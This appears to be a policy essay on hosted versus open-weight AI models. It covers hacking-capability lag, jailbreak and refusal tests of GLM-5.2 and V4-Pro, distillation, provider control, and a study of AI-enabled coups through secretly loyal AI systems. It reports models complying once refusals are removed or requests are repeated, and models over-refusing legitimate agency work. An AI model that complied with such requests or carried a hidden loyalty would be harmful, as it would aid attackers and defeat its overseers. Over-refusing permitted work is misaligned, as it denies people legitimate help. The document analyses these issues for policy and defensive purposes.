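$$\text{attacks averted} = N \times b \times (1 - s)$$

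The numbers in the table are invented. They assume 1,000 attempts, each of which would have led to one attack.

| Share of attempts blocked | 80% can switch | 50% can switch | 10% can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 450 | 810 |
| 99% | 198 | 495 | 891 |

If 80% of blocked attackers can switch to another model, improving the block from 90% to 99% averts only 18 more attacks per 1,000 attempts. Keeping the block at 90% but halving the share who can switch, to 40%, would avert 360 more. A provider's engineers can improve the block, but they have little influence over which models other companies publish.

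The formula treats a substitute as either perfect or useless, but most are somewhere in between, so the benefit of blocking also depends on how much worse the open-weight models are. If 80% of blocked attackers switch but succeed only half as often as they would have with the hosted model, a 90% block rate prevents 540 attacks instead of 180.

### Measuring the capability lag

Researchers usually measure how many months an open-weight model lags behind hosted models by finding the earliest hosted model that did equally well on the same tests and comparing the two release dates. This measures past lag and doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to match today's best hosted model.

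In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured models' general ability for the research organisation Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months.

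These scores are less precise than they look. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An average over several models is more reliable than a single comparison, but the change from three months to four is too small to support a strong conclusion.

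In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page or breaking a code, at levels from technical novice to expert. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

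The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out. V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore have been longer than seven months, so AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker might.

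### Why the estimates differ

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested the same two models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the US frontier by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

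Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote that has models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, and the best models may also score so close to full marks on an older test that it can't separate them. An estimate based only on public benchmarks could therefore make the lag too short.

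The length of the task also matters. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave the model long chains of attack steps. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack but never finished a whole chain. A criminal may therefore lose almost nothing by switching to GLM-5.2 to find a flaw, but loses much more if the model has to carry out an entire attack unaided.

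### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. The table gives the main results. The exploit test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets towards taking over the machine.

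| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

The institutes call these results preliminary and did not convert them into months. The overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based only on the exploit test. The institutes also switched off the American models' filters to measure full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less than the last column shows.

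A model that completes one attack in ten is still a concern, because a criminal with the weights can run it again without a provider counting the failures. If runs succeed independently at that rate, seven of them give a 52% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and on a real network the first failed attempt might alert somebody.

The next leading Chinese model was GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. By 16 October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks,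 most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, according to Epoch AI's analysis of Claude Mythos. AISI's four-month figure also covers short novice-level tasks, so comparing it with Epoch's six to seven months doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

The measurements suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months in 2026, and the longer lags are mostly on difficult or lengthy work. The fourth premise therefore holds for the newest abilities of the best hosted models but fails for nearly everything those models could do a year ago.

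### What GLM-5.2 will refuse

An open-weight model is a poor substitute if it refuses to help the attacker, so some evaluators test refusals as well as ability. The Next Web summarized the non-profit SaferAI's 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 in the headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's tests support a more qualified version of both claims, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the best hosted models and refused some requests.

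CAISI asked the model 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, such as how to sabotage a system or evade its defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks from the exploit test, which involve the same skills but have no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

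An attacker doesn't have to tell GLM-5.2 why he wants its help, so refusing only openly malicious requests will mostly stop careless people. CAISI regards its results as a minimum, because it tested the model as published, and anyone who runs their own copy can remove the refusals. AISI had even less trouble with V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

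### Krikorian's objection

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights, thinks the power to withdraw a model matters little. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that this power comes from a company's contract with its customers, so it applies only to them. He writes that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". He adds that most of the companies publishing leading open-weight models are outside the US government's reach, and that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

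Krikorian's statement about customers wrongly describes who misuses hosted models. Anthropic caught a Russian espionage group, data thieves and rocket builders using Claude, and could cut them off. Some used stolen keys, so they weren't legally customers, but the provider could still block those keys. Krikorian is right, however, that a provider's power over such people ends when they leave, and the lag measurements show that they can switch to other models.

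Switching may also take little work. Krikorian argues that much of an AI product's value now lies in the software around the model, which decides what the model can access, remember and do. He advises developers to keep a second model ready so that they can change supplier cheaply, and criminals can do the same. Anthropic notes that free attack software such as PentAGI reproduces much of the machinery behind the automated espionage campaign it uncovered in 2025. One group that Anthropic caught had connected an open-source attack program to its models through a gateway, which is software that passes requests on to a model. An attacker with this setup could lose access to Claude but still have the attack program and the gateway.

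The cost would not deter an attacker either. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Which models attackers choose

Many criminals go to a lot of trouble to get access to hosted models, which they would have little reason to do if open-weight models were just as good for crime. Anthropic describes a market in which thieves steal keys and login sessions, brokers buy them, and resellers use each one until it stops working. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, a fraud that works only if people want Claude in particular. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

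But stolen keys also give attackers free computing and help hide their identity, so their popularity doesn't prove that open-weight models are inadequate. The hunt for the unreleased model is better evidence, because it suggests that at least one group would put considerable effort into getting a more capable model.

All these cases come from a company that sees only people who try to use its own models. Somebody who runs GLM-5.2 at home leaves no record with Anthropic or Z.ai. But investigators with other sources, such as files seized from offenders or circulating online, have found that makers of synthetic child abuse images prefer open-weight models. Attackers probably choose hosted models when they need the best available ability and open ones when an older model will do, but the evidence is too one-sided to say how many are in each group.

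There is even less evidence about what people do after a ban. In the cases that providers have described, banned users often come back, as the operator behind the chikungunya application did. But providers find it far easier to recognise a banned user who returns than one who leaves for good. Nobody appears to have published a count of banned users who moved to open weights, so the share $s$ in the illustration remains a guess. Inference hosts could help estimate it by checking whether users banned elsewhere appear among their new customers, if providers were willing to share the account details.

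### What a lead of a few months buys

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to prepare. They can use a new model to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone can find the same flaws with an open-weight model.

A security fix protects people only once they have installed it. In October, Epoch reported an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, so anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong with the old version. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The model didn't have to discover the flaws itself, so hosted models' lead in discovering flaws didn't protect Firefox's users here. They would be safer if Mozilla shortened the time between publishing a fix and delivering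 it.

A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may run the same equipment for years. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. In response, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different organisations. Six months gives a software company with a good security team plenty of time to prepare its defences, but gives a small hospital very little. It is even less adequate for biological threats, if Amodei is right that defences take years to develop.

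As long as hosted models keep improving, they keep gaining abilities that open-weight models lack. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would keep pace, and its caution was justified in August at least. If Epoch counts from the release of GLM-5.3, that model was only as good as the hosted models of early 2026, before the jump. During those months, a block on Mythos Preview denied attackers an ability they could not get from a model they could download. But open-weight models eventually match any particular ability, and the same block is then worth much less.

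### Alexander's argument from a lasting lead

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about open weights in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He estimates that hosted models have been about six months ahead of open-weight ones for several years, and he expects this to continue. If their makers align them, meaning that the models reliably pursue the aims people intend, hosted models will have six months to warn people about the dangers of the next open-weight models and help them prepare. After that, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers.

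His figure of six months is close to the middle of the recent measurements. The claim that the lag has been constant is harder to check. AISI found that the lag on hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's general index showed a slight increase. Even if the average lag is six months, the lag for one dangerous ability could be much shorter.

Alexander uses the lead to argue against one danger, that a powerful AI system might try to take over. He calls human misuse "more troubling" and gives a different argument about it. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that a government that sees even a small AI-assisted attack will panic and ban open weights. He expects the same after a wave of expensive hacking. On this view, a ban beforehand isn't worth the political effort. He acknowledges the best counterargument,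 which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that no small attack may occur in time to serve as a warning.

His argument has another weakness. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, at least in countries that enforced it, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded. Governments would still face whatever the best open-weight model could do on the day of the ban. That may be tolerable for hacking, because people can repair software afterwards. For biology, it would be tolerable only if the first attack came from a model that was still fairly weak.

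A long lead doesn't help defenders unless they can use the hosted models to prepare. Hugging Face had to defend itself with GLM-5.2 because hosted models restricted security work. A provider that blocks defenders along with attackers wastes part of the time its lead provides.

### How distillation shortens the lead

Hosted models also help competitors catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much easier than working out how to solve the problems from scratch. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent it. Anyone who can buy or steal access can collect answers.

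Axios reported that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so any copying from GPT-5.5 must have taken less than eight weeks. American companies also have a commercial interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying, since it makes their rivals look less able and supports the case for sanctions. But Anthropic found evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent their customers' requests to Claude. The only case in its September report that involved its most capable models was also distillation.

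Distillation may not transfer every ability equally well. The Decoder raised this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. The idea is plausible because a distilled model can copy only the answers the original model gives. If a hosted model's classifiers block requests for exploits, anyone distilling it will collect many examples of good code but few working exploits. That could explain why K3 failed to take over the machine in any of the 41 exploit tasks. A simpler explanation is that exploits are difficult and K3 is a less capable model, and the test results are consistent with both.

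If the idea is right, a provider's classifiers delay the arrival of open-weight models with the same dangerous skills, as well as blocking individual attackers. That delay makes every other block more valuable. Detecting and banning distillers would have the same effect. This would be an advantage of central monitoring, but a limited one, because programming ability is useful for hacking and providers can't stop selling programming help.

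### Attackers who use both

An attacker can use both kinds of model. As open-weight models improve, it becomes easier to divide a task between a local model and a stronger hosted one, as in the test by Brown and colleagues, because the local model can do more of the work and the attacker needs the hosted one less often. GLM-5.2 completed an average of about 11 of the 32 steps in the network attack. An attacker might use it until it got stuck, ask a hosted model how to configure or debug one program, and then continue locally, so the hosted provider would see only a single technical question.

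Some attackers already use more than one model. Anthropic found that the hacktivist who targeted European political groups had built a system that checked findings from several AI models. If one provider had banned him, he could have continued with the others.

The fourth premise is harder to test when an attacker combines models, because evaluators usually measure each model separately. An open-weight model that never completes an attack alone may complete it with a few answers from a hosted model. Blocking the attacker from the hosted model could then still prevent the attack, but only if the provider recognised that an ordinary-looking question was meant to obtain the missing step.

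## Concentration of control over hosted models

A provider that can block an attacker everywhere can also block any other customer. The fifth premise of the argument for hosting is that the provider will use this power well, and critics doubt this for four reasons. One mistake by the provider can affect all its users at once. The provider can refuse, restrict or cut off anyone. A government can affect all the provider's users by pressuring one company. Whoever controls the strongest models might gain political or military power that nobody could check. Open weights would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

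### Mistakes that reach everyone

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flattering is the clearest example of a fault that spread to all users. A safeguard that suits most customers can also be wrong for a few. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

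A provider can also protect people too little. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made headlines for antisemitic responses and sexualized images. xAI hosted Grok, so it could have screened both kinds of output before anyone received them. Its failure to do this well enough counts against the fifth premise, whether it had loosened its safeguards or never built adequate ones. Park, writing for the trade publication Forkast, reports that a later model, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026 with no safety documentation. That makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards have improved.

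The usual reply is that customers can choose among several providers. Suppose that each provider has a 5% chance per year of releasing a seriously harmful update. If one provider serves everybody, there is a 5% chance that everybody gets it. If $k$ providers share the users equally, and each fails independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{all fail}) = p^k \qquad\qquad P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

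With four providers, the chance that all of them fail in the same year drops to one in 160,000, but the chance that at least one does rises to about 19%. On average, 5% of users still get a harmful update each year. Competition therefore means that each mistake affects fewer users, who can switch to another provider, but it doesn't make mistakes rarer.

Real providers are less independent than this. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Google both have agreements to use computing power from SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. A serious failure in SpaceXAI's data centres could disrupt several competing models on the same day.

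Outside auditors could catch some faults before release if they get access early enough. With GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the problem only after the update was released. Early audits are even more valuable for an open-weight model because its developer can't withdraw it. A mistake in an open-weight model also reaches everyone who downloads it, though it doesn't suddenly appear in software they already rely on.

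### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program that helps developers write code with AI models from several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models.

OpenAI could cut Cursor off because their contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a cutoff on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It added that it had to take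 more responsibility for how customers used its next model, Astra, because AI was becoming more capable.

These may well have been OpenAI's real reasons, but the company also sells its own coding tool, Codex. The market research firm IDC, in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), described the withdrawal as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument". The withdrawal both protected OpenAI from a customer it distrusted and hurt a competitor, so outsiders can't tell from it which reason mattered more.

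OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that also gave the program its newest models, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported. (SpaceX had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build.) OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections on how people could use its models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report, notes that the companies have disclosed almost nothing about these protections. It also repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing. Without more detail, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI got the safety assurance it had asked for, or whether it had exaggerated its concern in August or set it aside for money.

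The developers who used Cursor had broken no rules, yet for three months they did not know whether they would keep access to the models they worked with. They had alternatives, since Cursor offered other companies' models and IDC noted that they could still connect to OpenAI with their own API keys. A business that had built its product around one OpenAI model would have had more to lose and, without SpaceX's money, less influence over the outcome.

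### Fair treatment for ordinary users

Cursor at least got a reason and 76 days' notice. When a provider bans an individual, that person can usually appeal only to the provider. Few such appeals to Anthropic succeed, and nobody outside the company can check whether it was right to reject the rest.

Providers could offer users something closer to due process by telling them which rule they had broken and letting an independent reviewer examine disputed bans. They couldn't always give advance notice, because an attack can be over long before a notice period ends, as with the data thieves who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A detailed explanation can also teach an attacker which signals to avoid. A reasonable rule might let a provider suspend a suspected attacker immediately and review the decision afterwards, but require notice before it drops a customer for commercial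 reasons. The Cursor case would still be hard to classify, because OpenAI gave a safety reason for ending a commercial relationship.

Open weights are a much better remedy here than any appeals process. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer objects to the company's new owner. The company still depends on the developer for the next version, but what it has already built keeps working.

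### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments can use a provider's control for their own ends. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that an order to one company could make a model unavailable to everyone. A longer dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was about who decides what a model may do.

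Anthropic had willingly supplied models to the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The department used a special version called Claude Gov, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

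In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave it three days to accept, or the department would declare it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the department's partners. He said the government might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products,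 and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

The department's position was partly reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier's veto. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But that doesn't explain why the department needed Anthropic to delete the prohibition, or why it went beyond choosing another supplier when Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

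The court order also shows that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov. The system recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had to trust the department to follow them, although it could monitor ordinary users in real time. The case for central monitoring is usually made with ordinary customers in mind, but monitoring may be weakest where misuse could do the most harm.

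### Two courts and one supply chain risk

Courts are the natural check on a government that pressures a provider. The department had used two laws against Anthropic, which challenged them in two courts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, compares the decisions, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the laws differ.

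| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the risk require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it responded to failed contract talks |
| Was it lawful to act without hearing Anthropic first? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |
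| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, and that it dropped its claim that the company could secretly access Claude once the military was running it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

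The appeals court, ruling two to one, took a much broader view of risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The department feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The court found that fear reasonable and thought it enough that Anthropic's training shaped what the model would do. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

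National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in its way. By this reasoning, the government can exclude a company for training its models to refuse harmful requests, which is a basic safety measure. Other providers that want government work then have a reason to train their models to refuse less.

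The legal check was also slow. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic got its first final ruling six months after the ban began. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

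The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models can be critical to preventing a "top-down approach" in which a government interferes with access to information or services. This seems right for the public, because a government can forbid its contractors to use an open-weight model, but it can't switch off everyone's copies the way it in effect switched off Fable 5.

For the military, open weights would have had the opposite effect. The department could have downloaded a capable model, removed its refusals and used it for anything, with no supplier to object. Competition among hosted providers can also weaken a supplier's limits. It protects ordinary customers from one company's unreasonable refusal, but it lets a government look for the company that refuses least. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had plenty of others to choose from. Only a law that applied to every supplier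 and to the government itself would keep a limit on surveillance in place when a supplier agreed to drop it.

### A coup with fewer accomplices

The gravest of the four claims is about someone using AI to take power altogether. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that coups have always needed many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, so any of them can refuse, resign or warn the public. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a very small group might manage without their consent, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

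- **Open loyalty:** a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty:** the head of an AI project builds a hidden allegiance into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then help to carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people in a company or government keep for themselves AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

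This is a forecast about systems more broadly capable than people, and it depends on several uncertain steps. AI would have to replace soldiers as well as analysts, which would require large numbers of reliable robots or drones. One group would have to get well ahead of everyone else, or control the systems that everyone else depends on. The institutions that might stop that group would have to notice too late. Current evidence is limited to much smaller uses of AI. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that Claude was used in the US operation that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. This suggests that armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but people still planned and carried out the operation.

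The step about consent is the most convincing part. A soldier can disobey an illegal order, and so could a model trained to refuse. Anthropic's two prohibitions were a modest attempt to preserve such a check. The government's reaction shows how hard it may be for a single company to insist on one.

### How much open weights would help

Open weights do little to prevent a model from being made openly loyal to a leader, and might make it easier. A leader who wants an obedient army needs a capable model and the freedom to retrain it, and a downloaded model provides both. A company that hosts its model might refuse to help, though the government could try to compel the company, as Hegseth threatened.

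Open-weight models could help somewhat against secret loyalties, because independent researchers could examine the weights for signs of them. But a hidden behaviour may appear only under conditions that nobody thinks to test. Publishing a model also doesn't show which model is running inside a military robot. Auditors with access to the deployed system, its training records and the people who built it would have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty.

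Open weights would end exclusive access to the strongest model only if its developer published it, and a group planning to take power would not. Going by recent measurements of the capability lag, everyone else would have models from perhaps four to eight months earlier. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could still use those models to investigate what was happening, and no single company could take them away. But if progress became much faster, a six-month lag could leave them hopelessly behind. If the leader did publish its model, anyone who wanted help with weapons would have it too.

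Open weights remove only the advantage of having a better model, so people with more chips still have more power. If a government has 100,000 chips and its opponents have 1,000, the government can run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model. It can use those copies to monitor far more people, or to try far more plans and keep the best.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures that mostly don't depend on public weights. They say developers should write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest models with several independent parties. They also say governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Sharing a model with a legislature and the courts as well as the executive, for example, would spread its abilities without giving them to everyone, including criminals.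 Someone would still have to choose the recipients, and a government planning to abuse its power would probably want to make that choice itself.

### Dividing control without losing sight of attackers

Dividing users among several providers limits the damage any one provider can do, but it weakens monitoring because each company may see only its own part of the misuse, as with the dating-app business.

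Providers can recover some of this by sharing misuse data. Even an occasional tip can help, as when OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign. Regularly sharing details of stolen keys, network addresses and attack methods would let small providers benefit from what large ones learn, so a company wouldn't have to be enormous to defend against misuse effectively.

However, a shared list of banned people could recreate the problem that competition was supposed to solve. If five providers automatically accept each other's bans, someone banned by mistake at one company loses access to all five. Providers would reduce that danger if they shared evidence but made their own decisions, and if they recorded successful appeals and told everyone who had received the original report. Sharing descriptions of attacks raises fewer difficulties than sharing lists of people, because a provider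 can use the descriptions to train a classifier without knowing who was involved.

### Who controls the open-weight models

Open weights move some power from developers to users, but much of the rest stays with a few companies. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A powerful home graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of them. Most people who want to use K3 therefore depend on an inference host, which can close their accounts, though they can switch to another host.

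Training a new model costs far more. Reflection, an American developer of open models, agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 until the end of 2029, or $6.3 billion if the deal lasts. Axios reported that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Reflection promises its customers freedom from the large providers, but it could lose its own supplier, which sells a competing hosted model, at about the same notice as Cursor.

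Control over which open-weight models get published is also concentrated. Axios describes open-weight models as a category "currently dominated by China". Developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek decide what their models learn, which languages and subjects they handle well, and whether to make the next version public. The Chinese government could influence each of these decisions. An American company that builds on Moonshot's Kimi K3 is protected from a sudden cutoff because it can keep its copy, but it can't make Moonshot publish another model.

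In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main distribution site for open-weight models, for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia also publishes models, and it might rank them above other developers' models or make the site work best with its own chips. A distributor still has less power than a hosted provider, since removing a model from the site would make it harder to find but wouldn't affect existing copies.

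### Safety arguments and profits

Krikorian uses figures from a report by Mozilla, his employer, to argue that money explains much of the dispute. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work, he writes, but collect only about 4% of the revenue. If both figures are right, hosted models do two-thirds of the work for 96% of the revenue, and so earn about twelve times as much for each unit of work:

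$$\frac{96/4}{(2/3)\,/\,(1/3)} = \frac{24}{2} = 12$$

That gives hosted providers a strong reason to discourage customers from switching. The ratio probably overstates how much more customers pay for the same service, because they may choose hosted models for harder tasks. The 4% may also leave out what people who run a model themselves spend on chips and electricity. Krikorian does not explain how Mozilla measured "work". Mozilla also signed the July letter in favour of open weights, so its figures deserve the same scrutiny as a provider's.

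He also writes that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap enough to move the real competition elsewhere. He says this is evidence only of the incentives involved, not of a conspiracy. But the timing doesn't fit well. By his own account, Amodei warned Congress about open models three years earlier, and in 2020 OpenAI had made a similar argument for hosting GPT-3. Commercial interest played a part even then, but falling prices can't have prompted the argument, because it was made before prices fell.

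A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Anthropic's exclusion from military work cost it billions of dollars in lost business, by its own estimate. Adevărul reports that it later raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, so the dispute evidently did not ruin it. The refusal suggests that Anthropic will accept a loss over surveillance and weapons. It is little evidence of the company's sincerity about open weights, where its safety argument also serves its commercial interest.

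Companies that favour openness should face the same test. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and all six signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. If good models are free, customers can spend more of their money on the machines that run them. The letter also recommends that policymakers expand access to computing for startups and researchers. That may be good policy, but governments would probably have to buy much of that computing from the signatories. The letter defends distillation as a widely used technique, which suits companies that would rather learn from an expensive model than pay to develop one. Signing the letter required no sacrifice from these companies, though that doesn't make its claims about safety false.

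Some companies profit from both kinds of model. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their clouds and also signed the letter. SpaceX also signed it, and it sells the hosted model Grok and supplies computing power to Anthropic, Google and Reflection.

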